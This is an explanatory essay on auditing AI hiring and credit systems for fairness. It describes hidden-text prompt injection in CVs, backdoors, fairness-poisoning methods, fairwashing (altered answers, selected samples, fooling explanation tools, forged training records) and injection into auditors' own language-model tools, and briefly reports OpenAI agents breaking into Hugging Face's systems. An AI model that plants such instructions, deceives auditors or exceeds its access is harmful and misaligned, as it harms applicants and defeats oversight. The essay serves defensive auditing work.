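The rule was losing official support in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The department's announcement said the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that Supreme Court decisions over many years had found no such conflict with the Constitution, and that the office's opinion relied heavily on a concurrence no other justice had joined.

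National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) points out that the opinion is the executive branch's legal position, not a statute or a court decision. On 16 October, the EEOC sent the White House's regulatory office a final rule to withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. In its agenda, the EEOC projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, the EEOC's version of the guidelines remains in force for private employers.

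Withdrawing the rule wouldn't end liability for disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group regardless of intent. That liability comes from Title VII itself, so private plaintiffs could still sue, and states such as New Jersey and Illinois have their own rules on AI in employment. An auditor can still calculate the ratio but should check the rule's status on the date of the report. The rule has never applied to loans, although a lender's auditor may use the same calculation.

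### What a good finding can hide

Injection can also make an unfair system pass. Suppose the employer selects 300 applicants from group A and 250 from group B, a ratio of 0.83. If 20 of group B's selections depended on hidden text, a clean rerun would give the earlier figures of 300 and 230, and the system would fail. Reversing 11 of those 20 selections would be enough to change the finding.

A rare failure may hardly affect the ratio. Suppose a backdoor makes the model refuse anyone whose CV mentions a certain trade union, and four qualified applicants from group B mention it. The employer selects 290 people from group A and 280 from group B, so the ratio is 0.97. Without the backdoor it would have been 0.98. The system passes either way, and an auditor who looks only at selection rates has no reason to examine those four applications.

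The EEOC's guidelines can also lead an auditor to overlook the stage where an injection took effect. If the whole hiring process shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually don't expect the employer to evaluate its individual stages. Poisoning could make the CV screen reject qualified people from group B, but the overall ratio could still be above 0.80 if a later interview stage favoured that group. An auditor looking for injection should therefore test the automated stage separately.

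Comparing smaller groups can help, but it also produces false leads. An auditor who compares 500 employers, colleges and postcodes at the 5% significance level should expect about 25 apparent disparities by chance. Each disparity needs a follow-up test on new applications. A scan of the model that finds no triggers gives further reassurance, but only about the kinds of trigger it can detect.

### Poisoning aimed at fairness measures

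An attacker may want to make a model unfair, for instance to damage a competitor or exclude a group. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Solans and colleagues developed an early attack of this kind, using gradients to design poisoned records that create disparities between groups. The attack worked even when the attacker couldn't see inside the target model, because records designed against a substitute model also affected the target.

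Mehrabi and colleagues proposed two types of attack in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020). An anchoring attack places poisoned records where they will shift the model's boundary between favourable and unfavourable decisions. An influence attack increases the statistical association between the decision and a sensitive attribute, such as sex. Mehrabi and colleagues found that poisoned data designed to reduce accuracy was unsuitable for attacking fairness, so a filter tested only against accuracy attacks may give little protection to a fairness audit. A later framework, *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021), targeted both accuracy and fairness.

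Chan and Tong describe a newer attack in *Adversarial Bias*. The attacker trains a substitute model and uses it to find people whose predicted outcome differs from the one intended for their group. The attacker then copies these people's records, labels the copies favourably for the advantaged group and unfavourably for the other, and adds them to the training data. The attacker retrains the substitute on the new data and repeats the process.

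They measured the gap between women's and men's rates of favourable predictions, equivalent to the 7-percentage-point gap between groups A and B in the hiring example. They compared their attack with anchoring attacks. For each attack, they generated 100 candidate sets of poisoned records and kept the best by a chosen criterion. The table shows selected results from German credit records and from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending.

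| Data and model | Attack | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | New attack | −23.5 | +78.2 |
| German credit, logistic regression | Anchoring, chosen for unfairness | −6.5 | +37.2 |
| German credit, nearest neighbours | Anchoring, chosen for accuracy | −0.5 | −10.8 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | New attack | −28.1 | +76.8 |
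| COMPAS, logistic regression | Anchoring, chosen for accuracy | −0.3 | +15.5 |

The new attack usually caused the greatest unfairness, but an operator that monitors accuracy would probably notice it. Accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points across the 12 combinations of data and model, far more than the paper's abstract suggests. The anchoring attack on COMPAS is more worrying for an auditor because it widened the gap by 15.5 points while accuracy barely changed.

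Poisoned data can also improve a fairness figure. In the nearest-neighbours test it narrowed the gap, though this may be chance, since the German test set seems to have contained only about 200 people.

All these results come from adding one poisoned record for every clean one. The lender has 1,000 past loans, so an outsider would have to add another 1,000. Chan and Tong also assume that the attacker has the original training data. A supplier could meet both conditions more easily than an applicant. The auditor can check for poisoning by a supplier by retraining without one supplier's records at a time and comparing both accuracy and the gap between groups.

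### When an audit expires

An audit describes the system the auditor tested. If the lender retrains its scoring model every quarter, an audit of January's model doesn't cover April's, which has learned from records the auditor never saw. Cen and Alur say one advantage of black-box audits is that the test can stay the same when the training process changes. The auditor still has to rerun the test, because the old result may no longer hold.

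Decisions can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose the employer's language model looks up a list of recognised colleges. At the time of the audit, the employer selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 260 of 1,000 from group B, a ratio of 0.87. Someone later deletes three colleges from the list, and the employer now rejects 25 group B applicants it would have selected. The ratio drops to 0.78. The model file's hash stays the same, so the audit report also needs hashes of the reference files, prompts and settings.

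New applicants can also make an audit out of date. If a CV template with hidden text spread among one group's applicants after the audit, the selection rates would change even though the employer had changed nothing.

Retraining also complicates the usual remedy for small samples. When there are too few applicants for a reliable comparison, the EEOC's guidelines allow agencies to consider evidence from a longer period. If the employer retrains quarterly, a year of decisions comes from four models. One poisoned model could be very unfair while the average for the year looked acceptable. The auditor should report results for each version as well as the combined figure, and say where the samples are too small to support a conclusion.

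A full audit after every change would be expensive. The operator can instead rerun a fixed set of applications, compare decisions and selection rates with those of the audited version, and order a new audit if the differences exceed a limit agreed beforehand. The set should include applications from small groups and some with planted hidden text. The method works only if the operator doesn't tune the system to the set. An operator that rents its language model should also run the set regularly, since the supplier may change the model without notice.

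### Who is responsible for an attack

An operator may respond to a bad finding by saying that its system was attacked. In the hiring example, the employer could argue that outsiders wrote the hidden text, that its ratio would otherwise have been 0.82, and that it shouldn't be held responsible for other people's deception. Courts may well punish the person who planted the text. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* describes a Brazilian case in which a court fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition. The text was an instruction to the court's AI tools to review the petition without challenging it.

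The reply is that the employer chose to let a model read files from strangers, and that only the employer can inspect and log those files. A rejected applicant from group B can't examine group A's CVs. The risk is also so well known that lawyers routinely advise on it. Mintz, a US law firm, advises employers to look for hidden text, ask suppliers how they detect injections, test screening tools for manipulated outcomes, and keep records in case someone challenges a decision.

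According to the National Law Review, a US employer whose selection procedure causes a disparate impact under Title VII must show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer would find it hard to show this for a procedure that rewards invisible lists of skills. It might argue instead that the applicants, not the procedure, caused the disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel's position would make that argument easier by requiring plaintiffs to prove causation.

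The audit's conclusion then depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever disputes it has to provide the evidence. If the starting assumption is that the disparity came from the operator's system, the operator has to produce evidence of an attack. If the starting assumption is that there was an attack, the applicants have to disprove it without access to the files.

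The burden should normally fall on the operator, which would otherwise benefit from keeping poor records. The EEOC's guidelines already let agencies infer that a selection process had an adverse impact if the employer hasn't kept the required figures and a group is underrepresented in the job. An auditor could likewise refuse to adjust the ratio when the operator can't supply the original files.

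It may be unfair to hold operators responsible for every attack, because some attacks, such as an undetectable backdoor planted by a supplier, would get past any reasonable precaution. The auditor can therefore report the outcome, the cause and the operator's precautions separately. In the hiring example, the auditor would report that the ratio was 0.77, that hidden text explained 20 of group A's selections, and whether the employer checked for hidden text at the time. The employer may be right about the cause and still have failed to take reasonable care. Whoever was to blame, the employer should also reconsider any applicants who lost a place to someone whose application contained hidden text.

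### Legal duties

The EU AI Act treats systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk, but excludes fraud detection from the credit category. Most of the duties in the table below fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A lender that builds a scoring model for its own use can therefore be a provider. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law.

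New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. It is already in force but doesn't apply to loans.

| Provision | Main duty | Does it require a test for injection? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Manage training, validation and test data, including its origin, labelling and possible biases | No, although checks of origin and bias may reveal poisoning |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | No |
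| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Make the system resilient to attacks, with measures against poisoning and manipulated inputs where appropriate | Not a specific test, but it requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks where appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Keep automatic logs under the provider's control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Have an independent auditor test for disparate impact before first use and every year, and publish a summary | No |

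Article 15(5) comes closest to requiring an injection test. A provider can hardly show that it can detect attacks if it has never tried any, but the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for argument about which attacks to test. An instruction to rate an applicant highly seems to fit the article's description of inputs designed to make a model "make a mistake". It is less clear whether a hidden list of false skills fits, because the model may process the list correctly but have no way to detect that it is false.

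The logging duties may not preserve enough evidence. Article 12 requires the system to record events but doesn't expressly require the provider to keep each applicant's original file, which an investigator needs to prove that text was hidden. Keeping logs for six months can also be too short, because harm from a poisoned record may be discovered much later. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require longer retention.

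The AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, as Cen and Alur note. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider planned the changes and documented them in the original assessment. A planned update might therefore not need a new assessment, even if its training data contained poisoned examples that nobody had foreseen.

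New York City's rules require the auditor to calculate selection rates and ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, normally from past decisions, but set no pass mark. In the hiring example, an auditor could comply by publishing the ratio of 0.77 without reading any CVs, and that ratio would include the 20 selections that depended on hidden text. An employer that retrains its model quarterly could also use three later models before the next annual audit is due.

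### A model scope statement

An audit report can deal with these limits by stating exactly what the auditor examined. The statement below is for the hiring example, and its details are invented.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Version | We audited scoring model 4.2 and document reader 2.1, with a cut-off of 70. Appendix A lists the hashes of both models, the prompts and the reference files. |
| Period | The employer made the decisions between 1 March and 31 May 2026. It did not change any of the listed files during that time. |
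| Data sources | The employer gave us all 2,000 original CVs, the extracted text, the scores and the decisions. It gave us a list of training batches but not the training records. |
| Finding | The selection-rate ratio was 0.77. It was 0.82 after we reversed 20 selections in group A that depended on hidden text and left those places empty. |
| Injection tests | We compared every page with its extracted text. We reran each CV that contained hidden text 20 times with the text and 20 times without it. A colleague planted hidden text in 50 other CVs, 25 from each group, and our detector found 24 in group A and 23 in group B. |
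| What the tests could not detect | Our detector may miss up to about 15% of hidden text like the planted examples, and more of other kinds. We did not check whether visible claims were true. We could not test for poisoned training records, and we did not scan the models for backdoors. |
| Expiry | These findings do not apply after any change to the files in Appendix A. Selection rates may also change if applicants begin to use new kinds of hidden text. |

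## Checking that the auditor's evidence is genuine

The scope statement for the hiring example relies on CVs, scores and decisions that the employer supplied. An employer that expects a bad finding has a reason to change that evidence, which may be easier than changing the system. Fairwashing means showing an auditor fair-looking behaviour that differs from what the system does in use. The table shows how the lender could falsify four kinds of evidence.

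| Evidence | How the lender could falsify it | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test applications | Approve test applications that the live system would refuse | Decisions that ordinary applicants receive |
| A sample of past decisions | Hand over only decisions that look fair together | A complete list, fixed before the auditor draws a sample |
| Explanations of decisions | Respond differently when a query seems to come from an explanation tool | Decisions on similar real applications |
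| Training records | Supply records that did not train the model, or leave some out | Records held by banks, credit bureaus and data suppliers |

### Altered answers

Altering a few answers can be enough to pass an audit. The employer in the hiring example selected 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 230 of 1,000 from group B. If an auditor submits the same 2,000 applications as a test, the employer can pass the four-fifths rule by changing one answer in 200. Changing ten of group B's rejections to selections brings its total to 240, which is 80% of 300.

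*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an auditor who measures the difference d between two groups' selection rates and accepts up to ε. To pass, the operator has to change at least (|d| − ε) × n answers, where n is the number of test cases from the smaller group. With 200 cases from each group, an operator one percentage point over ε has to change only two answers.

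The auditor can include check cases, for which it already knows the live system's answer. If the operator alters m of n answers, and each of k check cases has a probability q of looking like any other case, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

If the operator alters ten in 2,000 answers, an auditor using 100 perfectly disguised check cases has a 39% chance of catching at least one alteration. The chance drops to 22% if the operator recognises half of the check cases. Raising it to 95% would take about 600 perfectly disguised cases.

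Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the whole test set from the operator instead. The operator answers a much larger set of cases, and the auditor reads only the answers it wants through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the operator from learning which answers were read. If the employer had to answer 20,000 applications, it would need to alter about 100 answers to raise the overall ratio to 0.80. It would need to alter more to be confident of passing, because the 2,000 answers the auditor reads might by chance include fewer altered ones than average.

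### Selected samples

An operator can mislead an auditor with records that are all genuine. Suppose the employer has 5,000 past applications from each group, with the same selection rates of 30% for group A and 23% for group B. It gives the auditor 1,000 from each group, chosen so that 300 of group A's and 250 of group B's were successful. The ratio of selection rates is then 0.83 instead of 0.77. A random sample of 1,000 from group B would contain at least 250 successful applications about one time in 20, so even an auditor who knew the overall rates would have little reason to suspect the figures.

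The auditor should choose the sample, but only after the employer has handed over a complete list of application numbers and a hash of the records. To check that the list is complete, the auditor can compare its length with an outside count, such as the number of confirmation emails the employer's mail provider sent.

Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Japanese regulators chose the keywords and celebrity names they used to look for scam advertisements, but Meta tracked their searches. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found, without systematically filtering all advertisements.

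### The Two-Source Audit Model

Laws may require an operator to build a special interface for auditors. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) proves that an auditor that sees only this interface can't detect altered answers that meet the fairness limit, no matter how many queries it sends. The paper's Two-Source Audit Model adds a second source that the operator doesn't control.

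1. The lender opens an audit interface that accepts applications and returns decisions.
2. The auditor submits its test applications.
3. The lender answers with either its real model or a fairer-looking substitute.
4. The auditor records the answers and calculates the ratio of approval rates.
5. The auditor collects decisions from an independent stream, such as the lender's public application page, and counts how many disagree with the interface.
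6. The auditor tests separately whether the ratio is below 0.80 and whether there are too many mismatches.

The last step gives separate verdicts on discrimination and concealment, which may call for different legal responses.

The two sources rarely match perfectly. The audit interface might have a field for sex, for example, while the public page asks only for a name. The auditor then needs a proxy, a rule that links the two, such as guessing sex from the first name. Wrong guesses cause mismatches even when the lender is honest. If the proxy has accuracy p and the lender has altered a share g of the cross-checked answers, the expected share of mismatches is

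gp + (1 − g)(1 − p)

The first term covers altered answers that the proxy exposes, and the second covers honest answers that it gets wrong.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a census dataset, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the rate for men. The simulated operator changed 32% of women's unfavourable predictions, which raised the ratio to 83%. The proxy guessed sex from the last letter of common French first names and was right 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

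The table shows the effect of an imperfect proxy, assuming that the lender altered 6% of the cross-checked answers and that the auditor accepts at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest lender.

| Proxy accuracy | Mismatches expected from an honest lender, of 127 | Mismatches needed to flag the lender | Chance of detecting the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | Over 99% |
| 94.2% | 7 | 13 | 66% |
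| 90% | 13 | 19 | 52% |

A perfect proxy would need only 49 cross-checks for a 95% chance of detection, while one with 94.2% accuracy would need roughly 300.

The published 70% is hard to reconcile with the formula. If the operator had altered 32% of all cross-checked answers, the auditor would expect about 43 mismatches and would almost certainly detect them. The 32% covers only women with unfavourable predictions, so a random cross-check of men and women would include a smaller share of altered answers. This may explain part of the difference. An auditor should calculate the number of cross-checks for its own proxy and sampling method instead of adopting 127 as a standard.

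Detection also depended on how the operator cheated. When it changed the predictions of women close to the cut-off, the auditor caught it only 37% of the time. More cross-checks help, but they use up queries the auditor needs to measure fairness. The paper reports that detection was certain with around 340 cross-checks, but the fairness ratio then had a margin of error of 57%.

The auditor has to measure the proxy's accuracy without the operator's help. Suppose the lender persuades the auditor that a proxy with 94.2% accuracy is right only 88.9% of the time. The auditor would then expect 14 mismatches from an honest lender, the same number it would see if the lender altered 6% of the answers.

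The second source must also be independent in practice. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change their internet addresses and imitate ordinary users so that the operator can't recognise them. But submitting invented loan applications may be illegal, so an auditor may need volunteers to share the decisions they received.

### Private knowledge of the right answers

If no independent stream exists, the auditor can compare the operator's answers with what it already knows about the task. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor with its own labelled dataset, such as past loan applications with known repayment outcomes. The auditor submits the applications and counts the answers that disagree with the outcomes. Too many disagreements suggest that the operator has altered its answers, because a business is unlikely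 to use such an inaccurate model.

Suppose good models get about 15% of such cases wrong, so the auditor allows 150 disagreements in 1,000 applications. The lender's real answers produce 145, but it has to approve 20 more people from group B to look fair. Most people it refuses would have defaulted. If that is true of 15 of the 20, changing their refusals to approvals adds 15 disagreements and removes five. The total rises to 155, which is over the auditor's limit and exposes the lender.

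If the lender knows the auditor's outcomes, it can instead approve 20 people whom it had refused but who repaid. The total falls to 125, so the false answers look more accurate than the real ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove more generally that an operator who knows which models the auditor would find plausible can always choose one that also looks fair. A public dataset therefore gives no protection, and an auditor should not reuse a private one after the operator has had a chance to look up the outcomes.

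Secrecy doesn't guarantee detection. In tests with US employment records and photographs of celebrities, operators could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the test set from 100 to 5,000 cases removed the room for concealment in only one of four settings, recognising smiling faces. Models do that task well, so the auditor can allow very few disagreements. Lending outcomes are much harder to predict, so an auditor would have to allow more. The method also fails when the auditor's data show no gap between the groups, because fair-looking answers then fit the data.

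### Models that change after the audit

An operator can also answer every query honestly and replace the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues study an operator that must keep its answers to the audited queries, in case the auditor repeats them, but can change all its other answers. They prove that if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing queries protects the auditor better than random sampling.

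The difference between two groups' approval rates can be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points, a range of 200 points. After an auditor has tested a tenth of each group, a lender with a fully flexible model can still shift the difference by up to 180 points without changing any answer the auditor has seen, because the lender could in effect memorise the audited applications and treat everyone else differently.

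In tests on two larger datasets, linear models left far less room for such changes than decision trees, which can memorise individual cases. On a dataset of only 395 students, simple models could also fit the data closely, so they too were harder to audit. A lender with enough data therefore makes its audit more reliable by using a simple scoring model. For any model, the auditor can compare the hash of the live file with that of the audited one, or return unannounced with new applications.

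### What internal access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, sending more queries or using a larger detector. In one experiment, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, the closest one on which the model made the opposite decision with similar confidence. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell honest responses from swapped ones, then tested it on models it had not seen.

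When the detector received only the query and a yes-or-no decision, its AUROC stayed at chance, about 0.50. Using more queries (up to 1,400 per model) or a detector with 200 times as many parameters did not help. The table shows how each further level of access changed the result, averaged over the amounts of data and compute.

| Additional access | Average gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's raw score | 0.08 |
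| The hidden layer closest to the output | 0.06 |
| The middle hidden layer | Almost none |
| The hidden layer closest to the input | 0.05 |

Together, the gains bring the average AUROC to about 0.69. A "yes" contains no information about which application produced it, but the layer closest to the input may still reflect the applicant's details. Once the detector could see internal values, more queries helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 100 queries per model.

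Measuring fairness required different resources. A larger detector reduced the average error in the estimated gap between groups by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who trusts the answers should therefore ask for more queries first, but one who doubts them has more reason to ask for internal access.

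The chance result doesn't contradict the Two-Source Audit Model, because the detector in this experiment had no independent stream to compare with the answers.

The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers with five input features and artificial data. It tested only one kind of manipulation, in which the developer returned real internal values from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers convincingly is harder than changing one output, but they did not test a developer who tried to do so. They trained the detector on a collection of about 1,050 models for which they knew which responses were honest, and few auditors could assemble one.

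Detectors may also fail on unfamiliar deception. In a separate test, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but 0.67 on other kinds.

### Misleading explanations

Auditors may use explanation tools to find out which facts about an applicant affected a decision. Two common tools, LIME and SHAP, make many altered copies of an application, run the model on each one, and estimate the effect of each fact from the results. The copies often contain unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. An operator can train a classifier to recognise these copies, then use a harmless model for them and a biased model for real applications.

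Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a detector for this trick called KNN-CAD. The auditor collects realistic applications and the model's decisions on them. For each new query, the detector finds the most similar realistic applications and separates those with the same decision as the query from those with the opposite one. It then calculates

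score = distance to the opposite-decision group / (distance to the opposite-decision group + distance to the same-decision group)

Suppose an application lies at a distance of 1 from similar refused applications and 3 from similar approved ones. If the model refuses it, the score is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If the model approves it, the score is 0.25, which is suspicious because the closest applications were refused. The auditor compares the scores of real applications with those of the tool's altered copies. If the copies have much lower scores, the operator may be treating them differently.

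Carmichael and Scheirer tested the method on data about reoffending, German credit and local crime rates. Each biased model was a simple rule based on one sensitive feature, such as gender in the credit data. For each tool, a single threshold separated all five attacks from the three honest models. With SHAP, the measure of suspicion was at most 0.00 for the honest models and at least 0.12 for the attacks. With LIME, the highest honest value was 0.11 and the lowest attack value was 0.12, so a threshold from this experiment might not work on another model.

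The auditor can also discard the suspicious copies and generate more realistic ones. In the tests, this made the hidden features visible in the explanations again. But collecting realistic applications can be expensive, and the researchers did not test an operator that cheats only occasionally. They also note that an operator might treat unusual queries differently to protect privacy or stop competitors from copying its model, so detecting the trick doesn't prove that the operator was hiding discrimination.

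### Can an operator forge training records?

An auditor who receives training records can retrain the model on them and compare the result with the live model. A match does not prove that the records are genuine, because different records can produce the same model. In the postcode example, the lender's model estimates a 92% chance of repayment because 24 of 26 loans were repaid. The lender could replace the 20 invented loans with 20 other invented loans that have more convincing names and incomes, and retraining would still give 92%.

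A log of every training step doesn't remove the problem. Many training programs take a small batch of records, calculate its average gradient and update the model:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × average gradient

A forger needs a different batch with the same average gradient. A simple scoring model with ten inputs has 11 parameters, so the forger has to match 11 numbers. A batch of 32 invented borrowers gives the forger 320 input values to choose, which normally leaves many solutions.

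Training logs for large models are much harder to forge exactly. For a model with a billion parameters, the forger has to match a billion numbers at every step, while a batch of a million tokens offers only a million choices, so an exact match with different text would be extremely unlikely. But even an honest log may not reproduce a large model exactly, because processors can round numbers differently. The auditor therefore has to allow a small discrepancy, and a forger only has to stay within it. Using the original hardware and software lets the auditor set a stricter limit.

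A match therefore shows only that the records could have produced the model, not that they did. The evidence is stronger if the lender gave a third party a hash of the data before training, because the lender could not then tailor the records to the auditor's questions.

The auditor also needs evidence from outside the lender to check for both invented and deleted loans. Confirming a sample of the lender's records with banks can expose only the invented ones. To find deleted ones, the auditor can start with defaults known to a credit bureau and look for them in the lender's records. If the lender has deleted 5% of its defaults, a random sample of 60 known defaults has about a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing.

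An operator can also use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about its data or model without revealing either. Godinot and colleagues mention a method for proving that a decision tree was trained fairly, but note that such methods typically need the operator's cooperation and may require heavy computation. A proof about invented loans would also be valid, because it concerns the calculation and not whether the borrowers exist.

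### Influence on auditors and their tools

The auditor may be dishonest too, especially if the operator pays for the audit. Most earlier research assumes that auditors are honest, but *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an operator that works through a colluding auditor. Its system, AUDITOPUS, compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones rather than with other auditors' reports, so it doesn't penalise an honest auditor whose results are unusual. An auditor who colluded from the first report might be harder to catch this way.

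Even if the auditor is honest, any CV, log or policy document that its language model reads may contain text that affects the model's output, whether or not the operator wrote that text. For example, an applicant's hidden instruction to rate the candidate highly is still in the file when the auditor's tool reads it. Instructions in poisoned reference texts misled the tracing tool RAGForensics in this way.

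Planted facts can work as well as instructions. If someone adds the line "second reviewer approved" to 40 case notes, the tool may count 40 human reviews that never happened. The auditor can limit the risk in several ways:

- Run the tool on copies of the files, on a machine that can't send messages or change the evidence.
- Compare each page with its extracted text before the language model reads it.
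- Use ordinary code to calculate selection rates and hashes, and have the language model only find passages and give their page numbers.
- Confirm important claims in another system, such as the reviewer's login records.
- Have a person read a random sample of the files in which the tool found no problems.

The auditor can also add a known fault, such as a decision dated before its application, to a copy of a submitted file. If the tool finds the same fault in a clean file but misses it in the operator's, something in the operator's file may be interfering with the tool. The auditor should repeat the test several times, since a language model can miss a fault by chance.

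### Deeper access against secrecy, privacy and security

Operators have good reasons to resist internal access. Goyal and colleagues say it could expose trade secrets and personal information, among other things. Even query access can let outsiders infer a model's characteristics, extract training data, train a cheaper copy or find ways around its safeguards. An applicant who obtained the weights of the lender's scoring model could calculate which false income would win approval.

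Restrictions can also leave an audit with too little evidence. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

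If the auditor is measuring approval rates, the lender could offer more queries instead of access to internals such as the model's weights. The auditor can check whether the answers are genuine against an independent stream of decisions, which also exposes none of the model's internals. The auditor has the strongest case for internal access when no such stream exists or when it has to look for a backdoor, although even full access can't reveal every backdoor.

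The auditor could examine the model on the lender's premises and take away only the results. This protects the weights and the applicants' records, but the lender could still load a substitute model. The auditor should therefore calculate the model file's hash with its own software and compare the model's outputs with decisions real applicants received.
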